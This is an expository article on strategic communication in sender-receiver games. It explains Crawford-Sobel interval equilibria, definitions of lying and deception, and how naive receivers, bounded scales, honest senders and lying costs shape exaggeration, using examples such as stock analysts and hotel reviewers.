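# Credulous and boundedly rational receivers as a source of lasting lies in sender-receiver games

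## Lies, deception, and why fully rational receivers are not fooled on average

A sender-receiver game models communication between two parties. The sender knows something that the receiver does not and that bears on the receiver's decision. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver reads it and takes an action that matters to both of them. Economists, philosophers of language and theoretical biologists use these games to study how much people can learn from one another when their interests partly conflict. An old problem in the field is to explain why anyone believes a message from a sender with an evident motive to mislead.

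Stock analysts are the textbook case of deceptive senders. During the technology bubble of 1999 to 2001, analysts at the bank Merrill Lynch rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). *Deceived while Rational?*, a lecture on game theory and gullibility by the economist Vincent Crawford (2019), describes how one of them, Henry Blodget, behaved, using papers from the American securities regulator's case against him. Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 in those years. He rated LifeMinders, an online marketing firm, 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while Merrill Lynch was courting it as a banking client, and he kept that rating as the share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. He wrote to colleagues, "I can't believe what a POS that thing is." He later paid millions of dollars in fines and received a lifetime ban from the industry.

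Blodget is the sender here and an investor is the receiver. The state, x, is what the sender knows and the receiver does not, in this case the stock's prospects. The message, m, is the published rating, whose literal meaning is a claim about the state. An analyst who wants to please a client firm would like investors to hold more of its stock than a well-informed investor would choose. His bias, b, is how far the action he wants exceeds the receiver's best action. Their interests still overlap a good deal, since both would rather the investor bought on good news than on bad. A rating is close to cheap talk, meaning a message that affects payoffs only through the receiver's response.

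Why, Crawford asks, would such a message fool anyone? On the standard theory it would not, or at least not on average.

### Communication by intervals

The theory dates from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the state x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − x)², so he wants y to equal x. The sender loses (y − x − b)², so she wants y to equal x + b. Both know b.

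If b is above zero, this game has no equilibrium in which the sender always reports x exactly and the receiver believes every report. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who knew that x was 0.5 would do better to report 0.5 + b, and a receiver who understood this would stop believing her.

What survives is vagueness. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval x falls in. The reason lies in how she compares two actions. With squared losses she prefers the higher one exactly when her ideal, x + b, lies above the midpoint between them. If she prefers it at one state she prefers it at all higher states, so the states that lead her to induce a given action form an unbroken stretch. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found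 incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

Take b = 0.1, and let the sender say "low" when x is below some cut t and "high" when it is above. A receiver who hears "low" knows only that x lies between 0 and t, and his best action is the middle of that stretch, t/2. When he hears "high" it is (1 + t)/2. A sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If she strictly preferred "high", so would a sender whose state was a hair lower, and that sender would abandon "low". Indifference puts her ideal action halfway between the two actions on offer:

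t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3, and the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The sender at the cut wants 0.4, and each action is 0.25 away from that. At x = 0.2 she wants 0.3 and prefers 0.15. At x = 0.35 she wants 0.45 and prefers 0.65. The upper interval has to be longer because its length raises the "high" action enough that a sender just below the cut doesn't prefer it.

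A sender with bias b = 0.1 cannot credibly add "medium" as a third report. A game-theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that applying the same indifference condition at every cut makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. Three intervals would then have lengths d, d + 0.4 and d + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small d is, so she can have at most two. In general, an equilibrium with k intervals needs b to be less than 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is 1/4 for two intervals and 1/12 for three. As the bias shrinks, the sender's reports can become finer.

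Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, which game theorists call babbling. The sender says the same thing in every state, or picks her words at random, and the receiver ignores her and takes the action that suits his prior beliefs, here 0.5. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because he learns nothing from her messages and she cannot influence him. Babbling is an equilibrium even when the players have identical interests, and once b reaches 1/4 it is the only one. Talk also conveys nothing when the sender wants the same action whatever the state. If a job applicant could raise his wage by calling himself able, he would do so whatever his ability, and employers would learn nothing. Where several equilibria exist, Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the one with the most intervals is best for both parties, judged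 before the sender learns the state, but the theory does not guarantee that the players will reach it.

In each of these equilibria the receiver is right on average. He chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", which are the averages of the states in which the sender sends each message. Over all states his action averages 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is the average state. The same holds for any sender strategy that the receiver knows. With squared losses, he chooses the average state given the message, so his errors average zero over many rounds. For example, if a sender adds 0.2 to every figure, a receiver who knows this subtracts 0.2.

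That argument depends heavily on what the receiver knows. As Crawford stresses, equilibrium combines rational choice with the far stronger assumption that players' beliefs about one another are coordinated. The investor must know how biased the analyst is and how an analyst with that bias writes.

The sender's bias gains her nothing on average and leaves both players worse off. With b = 0.1 and two intervals, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.031 and the sender's about 0.041. Under babbling the losses are 0.083 and 0.093. If the sender could bind herself to report x exactly, they would fall to 0 and 0.01. She would agree to this before learning the state, but no receiver could trust her to keep her word afterwards. Sobel (2019) makes the general point in *Lying and Deception in Games* that the ability to lie hurts both sides in games of this kind.

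A receiver who is right on average can still be badly wrong in a given case. When x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the sender says "high" and the receiver chooses 0.65, although 0.15 would have been closer to the truth. Sobel calls such a message damaging. The receiver knows that this happens one time in ten, but he cannot tell when. His only remedy is to ignore the sender altogether, which would leave him worse off.

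### When a message is a lie

The words "low" and "high" are arbitrary here. If the sender says "high" below 0.3 and "low" above it, and the receiver swaps his responses to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same action in every state. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that messages in the basic model take on meaning only through their use in an equilibrium. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments, point out that Crawford and Sobel did not specify what the messages were, so anyone running an experiment has to choose them. They trace sender-receiver games to the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced them in his study of convention. His example was the belfry of Old North Church, where one lantern meant that the redcoats were setting out by land and two meant that they were coming by sea. The lanterns had these meanings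 because Paul Revere and the sexton had agreed on them, and the opposite agreement would have worked as well.

In a game of pure cheap talk, an observer cannot tell whether the sender lied, because lying is defined only if messages have a literal meaning that does not depend on how the players behave. The usual way to supply this meaning is to make the messages statements about the state, such as "x is 0.7" or "x is below 0.3". Both players understand these statements, whether or not they use or believe them literally.

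Sobel calls a message a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be the true state. This definition depends only on the message and the sender's belief, so it leaves out the intention to mislead that some philosophers require. In support, he cites a study in which Coleman and Kay had people judge eight short stories. Actual falsehood and the intention to deceive both affected whether people called a statement a lie, but the speaker's belief that it was false mattered most.

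Honest and dishonest messages can lead to the same outcome. The sender with b = 0.1 can truthfully say "x is below 0.3" or "x is above 0.3". Or she can say "x is 0.8" throughout the lower interval and "x is 0.9" throughout the upper one, and lie in almost every state. If the receiver knows which message she uses in each interval, he chooses 0.15 in the lower one and 0.65 in the upper one either way. Sobel reports a result of the second kind from his work with Navin Kartik. When messages have a natural order, both players respect it, and the analyst repeatedly discards weakly dominated strategies, the only remaining equilibrium has senders using the highest messages, so they all exaggerate without fooling the receiver.

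Joseph Farrell tried to make the literal meaning of messages matter among rational players. Suppose the sender in the running example departs from her two messages and announces "x is above 0.63". A receiver who believed her would choose about 0.82, and the senders who prefer 0.82 to the action they get in equilibrium are, to rounding, those whose x is above 0.63. The claim would therefore be true if he believed it, so Farrell held that he ought to believe it. But then those senders would make the claim, and the two-interval equilibrium would no longer hold. In the leading examples of cheap talk, no equilibrium passes Farrell's test, and Matthew Rabin objected that the test rules out too much.

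Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe, so defining it requires an account of how he reads messages. Under Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive in a given state if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. (Formally, the beliefs after the deceptive message are a mixture of the beliefs after the other message and some beliefs that give the true state zero probability.) A sender can deceive a fully rational receiver in this sense. Suppose a stock is equally likely to be good or bad, and an analyst says "good" whenever it is good and half the time when it is bad. An investor who hears "good" then believes the stock is good with probability two thirds. If the stock is bad, the analyst has moved him away from the truth. But two thirds of the stocks she calls good are good, so his belief is correct on average.

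In a 2007 paper on credulous receivers, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani use "deception" more narrowly. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the receiver's prior information and the sender's actual strategy, so fully rational players cannot deceive each other in equilibrium. This usage matches the everyday complaint that analysts leave investors too optimistic as a rule.

Whichever definition one adopts, a sender can lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive without lying. If every referee inflates letters of recommendation, and every employer knows by how much, the letters are lies but the employers' beliefs are accurate. Sobel notes that this is commonly called puffery. Crawford takes an example of deception without a lie from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming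 waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights campfires there, accurately signaling his position. Cao Cao expects a trick, infers that the ambush is on the main road, and takes Huarong Road.

### Receivers who do not undo the message

Crawford acknowledges that the interval equilibria capture intentional vagueness and the freer flow of information as interests converge. They do not explain systematic deception such as Blodget's, or why senders lie in the direction that would move a trusting receiver toward the action they want. Receivers in laboratory experiments are also more trusting than any equilibrium predicts. For senders to lie and be believed in equilibrium, the model needs a different assumption about receivers.

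Lies can fool receivers on average only if some receivers fail to undo the sender's strategy. The simplest example is the naive receiver, who takes the message at face value and acts as if x = m. A strategic receiver uses his knowledge of the sender's strategy to infer the state from the message. Any lie deceives a naive receiver, because it leaves him certain of something false. Receivers who discount the message but reason only a step or two ahead may also fail to undo the strategy.

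Economists include naive receivers in an equilibrium by holding their behaviour fixed. Such a receiver is a behavioral type, which the glossary of Sobel's survey of signaling games defines as a player constrained to follow a given strategy. The requirement that no player can gain by deviating applies only to the strategic players, who do the best they can against one another and against the naive players, whose numbers they know.

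With this change, the sender can no longer swap "high" and "low" without consequence, because a naive receiver responds to the literal message. How far she exaggerates depends on the share of naive receivers in her audience. If all her receivers were naive, a sender with b = 0.1 would report x + 0.1 wherever the scale had room, and get exactly the action she wanted. In those states her receivers would always act 0.1 too high, with no errors in the other direction to cancel this. The assumption of fixed behaviour leaves open whether real people would keep making such a one-sided mistake.

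## How a share of naive receivers makes exaggeration an equilibrium

When every receiver is naive, a sender names the action she wants. A mixed audience makes her task harder, because strategic receivers draw inferences from the same number that steers the naive ones. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that she exaggerates more as naive receivers become scarcer.

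The players have the same squared losses as before. A share α of the receivers are naive and the other 1 − α are strategic. The state, previously between 0 and 1, now has no upper limit, and the message is a number on the same scale. Kartik and his co-authors think this is sensible for forecasts of a share price or assessments of a student's ability, which have no obvious ceiling.

Naive receivers take the reported number at face value, so the sender's choice of number affects the sender's payoff directly, as well as through what strategic receivers infer from it. A few naive receivers therefore turn cheap talk into costly talk, even though sending a message is still free.

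### An analyst and the whole market

Suppose that an analyst publishes an estimate of a share's value and cares about the average response of all investors. Write x̂(m) for the state that strategic investors infer from the report m. The average action is then (1 − α)x̂(m) + αm, and the analyst chooses m to make this loss as small as possible:

[(1 − α)x̂(m) + αm − x − b]²

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

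2 [(1 − α)x̂(m) + αm − x − b] · [(1 − α)x̂′(m) + α] = 0

where x̂′(m) is the rate at which strategic investors raise their estimate as the report rises. If higher reports go with higher states, this rate is positive. The second bracket is then positive too, so the first must be zero. Now look for an equilibrium in which every state has its own report (a separating equilibrium). Strategic investors then infer the state correctly, so x̂(m) = x, and the first bracket gives

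(1 − α)x + αm = x + b, and therefore m = x + b/α.

The analyst overstates every value by b/α. Strategic investors know this, so they subtract b/α and learn the true value x. Naive investors believe the report, so their actions are b/α too high. The average action is therefore x + b, which is what the analyst wanted.

Suppose a share is worth $20 and the analyst has a bias of $1. If half the investors are naive, she publishes $22. The naive investors act on $22 and the others on $20, for an average of $21. If only one investor in ten is naive, she publishes $30, and the average is again $21. She wants the average to be $1 above the true value, and only naive investors overestimate it, so she has to exaggerate more when there are fewer of them.

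She can't do better by publishing any other figure, including the true one. With half the market naive, a report of $20 would lead strategic investors to act on $18, and the average would fall to $19. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes the same problem for a sender who is penalized for lying and faces only strategic receivers. Once those receivers expect exaggeration, they take a truthful report to mean that the true value is lower.

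Kartik and his co-authors prove that no other smooth, non-decreasing strategy reveals every state to strategic receivers in this setting. The first-order condition has a second solution, in which the second bracket is zero and the analyst publishes lower numbers for better shares. A higher figure then raises naive investors' estimates and lowers strategic investors' estimates by amounts that cancel, so she is indifferent among all reports. Kartik and his co-authors set such decreasing strategies aside as implausible.

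### One buyer who may be naive

A real estate agent who talks to a single buyer is in a different position. The buyer is naive with probability α, and she cannot tell which kind she has. With no crowd to average over, she gets either a naive response or a strategic one, and her expected loss is

(1 − α)(x̂(m) − x − b)² + α(m − x − b)²

The first-order condition, after dividing by 2, is

(1 − α)(x̂(m) − x − b) x̂′(m) + α(m − x − b) = 0

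In a separating equilibrium x̂(m) = x, so the first term becomes −(1 − α)b x̂′(m). If the agent inflates by the same amount in every state, the strategic buyer's estimate rises one for one with her report, and x̂′(m) = 1. That leaves

α(m − x − b) = (1 − α)b, and therefore m = x + b/α.

The agent uses the same strategy as the analyst but stops at this number for a different reason. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, explain that she weighs the effects of inflation on two kinds of buyer. A strategic buyer takes the action x, which is b below her ideal, so she would like to push him up. A naive buyer already acts above her ideal, so pushing him further hurts her. With b = 1 and α = 0.1, she inflates by 10, so the strategic buyer acts 1 below her ideal and the naive buyer 9 above it. Under squared losses, one more unit of inflation raises her payoff by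 about 2 if the buyer is strategic and lowers it by about 18 if he is naive. Weighted by the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain and the loss are both 1.8. If strategic buyers expected and subtracted any smaller inflation, the gain would outweigh the loss, and she would inflate more.

The average of the two possible actions is x + b in this case too. But the agent never gets the average. She gets an action of x with probability 1 − α and an action of x + b/α with probability α, and a squared loss penalises that spread. Her expected loss is

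(1 − α)b² + α(b/α − b)² = b²(1 − α)/α

With b = 1, her expected loss is 1 when α is one half and 9 when α is one tenth. If she reported the truth and every buyer believed it, they would choose x and she would lose b², or 1. So when fewer than half of buyers are naive, she would be better off being honest and believed. But she can't gain by becoming honest on her own, because strategic buyers would still discount her report. When α is one tenth, they expect her to inflate by 10, so if she truthfully says 20, they act on 10 and her expected loss rises from 9 to 109.

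A house cannot be worth less than zero, and this floor lowers the sender's inflation when the house is worth little. Kartik and his co-authors make the usual assumption that the sender in the lowest state reports as if the strategic buyer already knew the state, since he cannot think any worse of the house. Her best report is then b, which moves a naive buyer to her ideal action. Inflation rises from b toward b/α as the state increases. With b = 1 and α = 0.5, the first-order condition gives inflation of 1 when the house is worth 0, about 1.5 at 0.2, about 1.9 at 1.4, and nearly 2 above that. An analyst who addresses a whole market inflates by the full b/α even at the floor, because she needs that much to bring the market's average response to her ideal.

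### Who loses how much

The table uses b = 1 and an unbounded scale. The third column gives a naive receiver's loss, (b/α)². The fourth gives the average loss across naive and strategic receivers, which is α × (b/α)² = b²/α because strategic receivers lose nothing.

| Share naive (α) | Inflation (b/α) | Loss of each naive receiver | Loss averaged over all receivers | Sender's loss, whole audience | Sender's loss, one receiver |
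|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

Strategic receivers do better here than in the interval equilibria of the standard game. They learn the state exactly because the naive receivers' overreaction stops the sender from inflating further. The naive receivers bear the loss, and each of them loses more as their share falls.

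The table implies that consumer education can raise the average loss. Suppose a campaign teaches investors to discount analysts' reports and cuts the naive share from one half to one tenth. The four in ten investors who learn to discount go from a loss of 4 to 0, but the one in ten who remain naive go from 4 to 100, and the average loss rises from 2 to 10. This assumes that the analyst notices the change and adjusts, and that strategic investors know by how much. It also depends on measuring loss as the squared error. The average overshoot across all investors is b whatever the naive share, so if loss were simply the size of the error, the average would stay at 1 and the campaign would only concentrate the same harm on fewer people. The model holds α fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that naive investors would stop believing the reports after such large losses.

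Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the sender's bias b is safer than warning her audience. Halving b halves the inflation and cuts each naive receiver's loss to a quarter, and it leaves no receiver worse off. They suggest cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them. Kartik and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to rules that require banks to separate research from investment banking. A bank with naive customers gets the market response it wants, so it may see no reason to separate the two businesses voluntarily. Requiring the separation protects the naive customers without hurting the strategic ones, who decode the reports either way. In the standard model the rule seems unnecessary, because bias only makes the bank's reports less informative and the bank should want the separation itself.

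Ottaviani and Squintani show that a receiver who is certain to be naive does better, before anyone learns the state, than a fully strategic receiver in the standard game. In the earlier example, with b = 0.1 and a state x between 0 and 1, the strategic receiver's expected loss was about 0.031 in the two-interval equilibrium. A receiver whom the sender knows to be naive hears x + 0.1, or 1 if that would exceed 1, and his expected loss is about 0.009. He in effect lets the sender decide, and she chooses an action only slightly too high. A strategic receiver's suspicion removes that small error, but he loses most of the information. A naive receiver is seriously harmed only when naive receivers are rare, because the sender then chooses her message for receivers who will discount it, and he takes it literally.

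### Receivers who discount a little, and receivers who exist only in the sender's mind

Few people believe every word of an advertisement. Kartik and his co-authors allow for this by including partly naive receivers, who know that the sender may be misleading them but do not work out her strategy. On hearing m, such a receiver uses a rule of his own to form an estimate that rises with m but never exceeds it. For instance, he might halve every figure he hears.

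A sender who knows the rule a naive receiver uses to discount messages can undo it. Suppose b = 1, half the market is naive, a share is worth $20, and all the naive investors halve what they hear. The analyst still needs them to act on $22, so she publishes $44. Strategic investors invert the new strategy and still act on $20. In general, with an audience, the sender chooses whatever message leaves partly naive receivers with the estimate x + b/α, and the first-order condition for a single receiver works out the same way. Discounting by a fixed rule therefore inflates the messages and leaves the receiver's error unchanged. It protects him only if there is a limit to what he will ever believe, which has the same effect as an upper limit on the message scale.

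The inflation depends on what the sender believes about her receivers rather than on what they are like. Kartik and his co-authors remark in a footnote that the receiver need not have any chance of being naive, as long as the sender believes, perhaps wrongly, that he could be. Suppose the real estate agent thinks that one buyer in ten is naive, when every buyer is strategic and knows what she thinks. She inflates by 10 and every buyer subtracts 10, so her reports are lies but deceive nobody. Inflated language is therefore poor evidence of credulity, and testing whether lies work requires looking at what receivers do after hearing them.

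Strategic receivers must know what share of receivers the sender believes is naive. If an analyst with a bias of 1 believes that one investor in ten is naive, she inflates her figure by 10. A strategic investor who thinks she believes the share is one in two subtracts only 2, so his estimate is 8 too high even though he doesn't take her figure literally. The correction of b/α is harder to get right than the correction for bias in the standard model, because the receiver must know both b and the share that the sender believes is naive.

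*Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, a working paper by Zhou (2022), lets the sender, an advertiser, spend money to make receivers more credulous. If strategic receivers can see how many naive ones she has created, an equilibrium that reveals every state to them can exist. Zhou's conditions imply that the naive share must then exceed one half, since with a smaller share she would do better to have none. If strategic receivers cannot see the share, this equilibrium disappears. Only the naive receivers give the advertiser a reason to limit her exaggeration, so she would secretly create none, save the money and exaggerate freely. Strategic receivers anticipate this and stop trusting the fine detail of her claims. In this model, the advertiser gains from being able to create naive receivers only if strategic receivers can see how many she creates.

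### What the result depends on

Squared losses keep the formulas simple, but Kartik and his co-authors prove three existence results under much weaker assumptions. The first covers a sender who cares about the average response of an audience, with or without a floor under the state. It assumes only that her ideal action rises with the state at least as fast as the receivers' does. The second covers a single receiver when the state has a floor, and shows that there is exactly one smooth separating equilibrium in which the sender in the lowest state reports as described above. The third covers a single receiver when the state has neither floor nor ceiling. It assumes that the sender's loss depends only on how far the action is from her ideal, and it establishes existence but not uniqueness. With squared losses, x + b/α is the simple solution in that case, but the first-order condition also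 allows strategies with heavier inflation at low states that shrinks toward b/α as the state rises.

These results hold however likely the various states are, but they all require a state with no upper limit, as Kartik stresses in his 2008 paper. The sender must always have a higher number to report. If the scale has a top, she eventually runs out, and the highest states have to share messages. The messages then no longer reveal every state exactly, and the analyst is no longer guaranteed her ideal action. Over the lower part of the scale, reports are still inflated and naive receivers are still deceived, provided the bias is small enough relative to the scale's length.

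An unlimited scale also produces strange behaviour as the naive share shrinks toward zero. With no naive receivers, the sender can convey only intervals, but with one in a thousand she reveals the state exactly, by overstating it by 1,000 times b. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find a parallel when every receiver is rational and untruthful reports lower the sender's payoff. As that penalty shrinks toward zero, her reports come to reveal everything she knows, but the exaggeration and her total loss grow without limit. They observe that such a sender would probably refuse to communicate if she could. The real estate agent probably would too, since her expected loss of b²(1 − α)/α also grows without limit. The analyst who addresses a whole market loses nothing however few naive investors there are, so her reports at α = 0.001 are odd only in their size.

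The game also has other equilibria. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that any interval outcome of the standard game remains an equilibrium outcome when the naive share is small enough, whether the scale is bounded or unbounded. For example, the sender with b = 0.1 who divides the states at 0.3 can say "x is 0.15" for every state below the cut and "x is 0.65" for every state above it. Naive receivers take these numbers literally, strategic receivers infer the averages, and both act on 0.15 or 0.65. The naive receivers are right on average, so credulous receivers do not by themselves guarantee systematic deception.

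The sender keeps to her two numbers because of how strategic receivers would respond to any other. Suppose that one receiver in ten is naive and that she says "x is 0.2" when strategic receivers expect 0.15. The naive receiver would act on 0.2. To deter her, the strategic receiver must act on about 0.144, which keeps the expected action at 0.15 but makes the action vary, which she dislikes. He therefore has to treat a slightly higher claim as a sign of a slightly lower state. Ottaviani and Squintani concede that such beliefs are somewhat implausible. When the state has no limits in either direction, the strategy x + b/α avoids this difficulty because it uses every number, so no report is unexpected.

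Kartik and his co-authors focus on the separating equilibria partly for this reason. They suggest, but do not prove, that a standard test of what receivers should infer from unexpected messages would select these equilibria. They also note that a sender who faces one receiver may do better in equilibria where some states share a message than in the fully revealing one, at the strategic receiver's expense.

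## What limits exaggeration: the top of the scale, honest senders and penalties for lying

Hotel scores end at 10 and school grades end at A, so a sender who overstates everything by a fixed amount cannot keep doing so near the top of the scale. What she does there affects naive and strategic receivers differently.

### When the scale has a top

Suppose a reviewer scores hotels from 0 to 10, and a hotel's true quality x is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. She earns commissions, so she wants each reader to act as if the hotel were half a point better than it is (b = 0.5). Each reader is naive with probability α = 0.5. If the scale had no top, she would overstate every hotel's quality by b/α = 1 point. A hotel worth 5 would get a 6, but one worth 9.5 would need a 10.5, and Ottaviani and Squintani assume that even a naive receiver never believes a number above the top of the scale.

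In the equilibrium they construct, the reviewer overstates by one point up to some cut and gives every hotel above the cut a 10. Call the length of that top stretch g, so that the cut lies at 10 − g. At the cut she must be indifferent between her two options. If she gives the usual inflated score, a naive reader acts half a point above her ideal and a strategic reader half a point below it, so her expected loss is 0.25. If she gives a 10, the naive reader lands g − 0.5 above her ideal. The strategic reader acts on the middle of the top stretch, which is g/2 − 0.5 above it. The two losses are equal when

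½(g − 0.5)² + ½(g/2 − 0.5)² = 0.25

and this gives g = 1.2. Hotels worth less than 8.8 get a score that reveals their exact quality to a strategic reader, and all the others get a 10.

The reviewer starts bunching hotels at 10 before the top of the scale forces her to. She could still give a hotel worth 8.9 a 9.9, but she prefers to give it a 10 because that leads a strategic reader to act on 9.4, which is exactly what she wants for that hotel, and raises the naive reader's estimate by only 0.1 compared with a 9.9.

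The cap at 10 helps naive readers but hurts strategic ones. A naive reader who sees a 10 overestimates the hotel by 0.6 on average, compared with a full point for lower ratings. A strategic reader can work out a hotel's exact worth from a 7, but from a 10 he can infer only that it is between 8.8 and 10.

When half the readers are naive (α = 0.5), the top stretch is always 2.4 times the bias, however long the scale. With a bias of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, it would run from 98.8 to 100. An unlimited scale is therefore a good approximation when the bias is small relative to the range of states. The equilibrium with this top stretch requires a bias below about 28% of the scale's length.

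A smaller naive share lengthens the top stretch and eventually splits it. Ottaviani and Squintani find one bunch when α exceeds 1/4, two when α lies between 1/12 and 1/4, and more below that. In the standard game, the bias had to fall below these same thresholds to allow two and then three intervals. Within the top stretch, naive readers hardly affect the sender's choice between bunches, because she separates the bunches with nearly identical numbers, such as 9.99 and 10. Naive readers respond to both numbers in almost the same way, while strategic readers treat them as different messages.

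The reviewer never gives scores below 1 or between 9.8 and 10 in this equilibrium. To keep her from using them, Ottaviani and Squintani assume that a strategic reader who sees a 0.5 concludes that the hotel is perfect. They chose this belief to give the equilibrium its best chance of holding, but few real readers would share it. More plausibly, a reader would take any score below 1 as a sign of the worst hotel. The reviewer's exaggeration would then start at half a point for the worst hotel, as the real estate agent's did for a worthless house. It would reach almost exactly one point well before 8.8, so the top of the scale would look the same.

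### Adding honest senders

If some reviewers always tell the truth, no score is unexpected, because an honest reviewer gives a 0.5 to a hotel worth 0.5. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studies this case on a bounded scale. The sender is honest with some probability, in which case she reports m = x, and the receiver is naive with an independent probability.

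A strategic receiver now cannot tell whether a high claim is the truth from an honest sender or an exaggeration from a dishonest one whose state is lower. He therefore discounts the claim but cannot recover the state exactly. Chen finds that dishonest senders exaggerate, strategic receivers are sceptical, and messages cluster. She also finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. This can happen because a claim too modest for any dishonest sender to make must come from an honest one, so the receiver can believe it fully. A slightly bolder claim could come from either kind of sender, so he discounts it.

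As honest senders and naive receivers both become very rare, the outcome approaches the standard game's most informative equilibrium, the one with the most intervals. Standard theory gives no firm reason to expect that equilibrium rather than the others, including babbling. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, trace the result to a condition they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets this condition if the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as she would if the receiver knew her state.

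On the ten-point scale with b = 0.5, the standard game has three equilibrium outcomes. The sender in the lowest state wants an action of 0.5, but a receiver who knew her state would choose 0.

| Equilibrium of the standard game | Action induced by the lowest state | Distance from that sender's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 5 | 4.5 |
| Two intervals | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three intervals | 0.67 | 0.17 |

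A dishonest sender in state 0 prefers her equilibrium outcome to being recognised only in the equilibrium with three intervals. In the other two equilibria, she would like to prove that her state is 0, and the presence of honest senders lets her do so. If no dishonest sender ever reports 0, a strategic receiver who hears "0" knows that the report is honest and acts on it. The dishonest sender in state 0 would then report 0 herself, and the equilibrium would break down.

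The condition also implies that the number of intervals must be as large as possible. If the lowest interval has length d, the lowest action is d/2, which is within b of her ideal, b, only if d is at most 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so whenever d exceeds 4b there is room for an equilibrium with one more interval. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of preferences and distributions, under a regularity condition that this example meets.

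The proof considers only equilibria in which a sender with a higher state never sends a lower message. Chen and colleagues note that the selection can fail without this restriction. In a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the standard game is the limit of equilibria of the game with honest senders and naive receivers. Babbling can therefore survive, but only if a sender with a higher state sometimes sends a lower message. The restriction is reasonable where higher messages ordinarily indicate higher states, as with scores and price targets.

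Chen finds that, in the limit, dishonest senders use only the top messages. Strategic receivers read these as three codes that tell them which interval the state is in. A rare naive receiver hears something close to 10 whatever the truth is, so his estimate is about 5 points too high on average. The ceiling therefore removes the odd prediction that one naive receiver in a thousand makes the sender reveal everything, but the rare naive receiver still fares worst.

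### When lying costs the sender something

A sender may also hold back because lying is expensive. Auditors may catch a taxpayer and fine her, a manager has to spend time falsifying accounts before she can report higher profits, and many people dislike lying. Kartik and colleagues work out an example in which every receiver is strategic and the sender pays a penalty that grows with the square of the lie. Her total loss is

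(x̂(m) − x − b)² + k(m − x)²

where x̂(m) is, as before, the state that a strategic receiver infers from m, and k measures how heavily she pays for lying. In an equilibrium that reveals every state, x̂(m) = x. The first-order condition is then

b x̂′(m) = k(m − x)

Where the sender inflates by a constant amount, x̂′(m) = 1 and m = x + b/k. Exaggerating slightly more would move the receiver toward her ideal, but the extra penalty cancels the gain. If the state cannot fall below 0, the sender tells the truth in the lowest state, and inflation rises toward b/k as the state increases. With b = k = 1, inflation is about 0.5 at x = 0.2 and about 0.9 at x = 1.4.

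The sender's lies deceive nobody, because every receiver subtracts b/k from her message and acts on the true state. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, she overstates by 2 and her receivers subtract 2. She loses 1 because the action falls short of her ideal, and another 2 in penalties.

On a bounded scale, Kartik finds much the same pattern as with naive receivers. Senders with low states reveal them through inflated reports, and those with high states bunch on the highest claim. As k grows, the bunching shrinks and reports approach the truth. Some bunching remains however heavy the penalty, provided no claim carries a lower penalty for the highest type than the truth. When k is small, senders may need several bunches at the top, distinguished by wording. Kartik's example is "my type is t" and "you should believe that my type is t", which make the same literal claim and carry the same penalty.

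Kartik shows that a receiver who is naive with probability q has the same effect on the sender as a lying cost of intensity k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest at the message that would lead a naive receiver to take the sender's ideal action, rather than at the truth. Someone who sees only reports and true states can't tell from the size of the inflation whether naive receivers or lying costs caused it. If reports exceed the truth by 2b, for example, half the receivers could be naive, or all of them could be strategic and k could be one half.

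To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs to know receivers' actions and the actual state. If lying costs explain the inflation, receivers' errors average zero after every message, and everyone with the same information responds alike. If naive receivers explain it, the average action is too high by b, at least away from the top of the scale, and receivers respond differently to the same report, some acting on the reported number and others on a much lower one.

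Changes in the sender's circumstances provide further evidence. Stricter auditing should reduce inflation if lying costs are limiting it. If the sender starts addressing professionals instead of the general public, a model with naive receivers predicts more inflation, while a model with lying costs alone predicts no change. But this second comparison shows only what the sender believes about her audience.

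Senders also differ in their attitudes to regulation. A bank with naive customers may see no reason to give up its conflict of interest, but a bank that is penalized for lies its customers see through would gain from a rule that removed the conflict.

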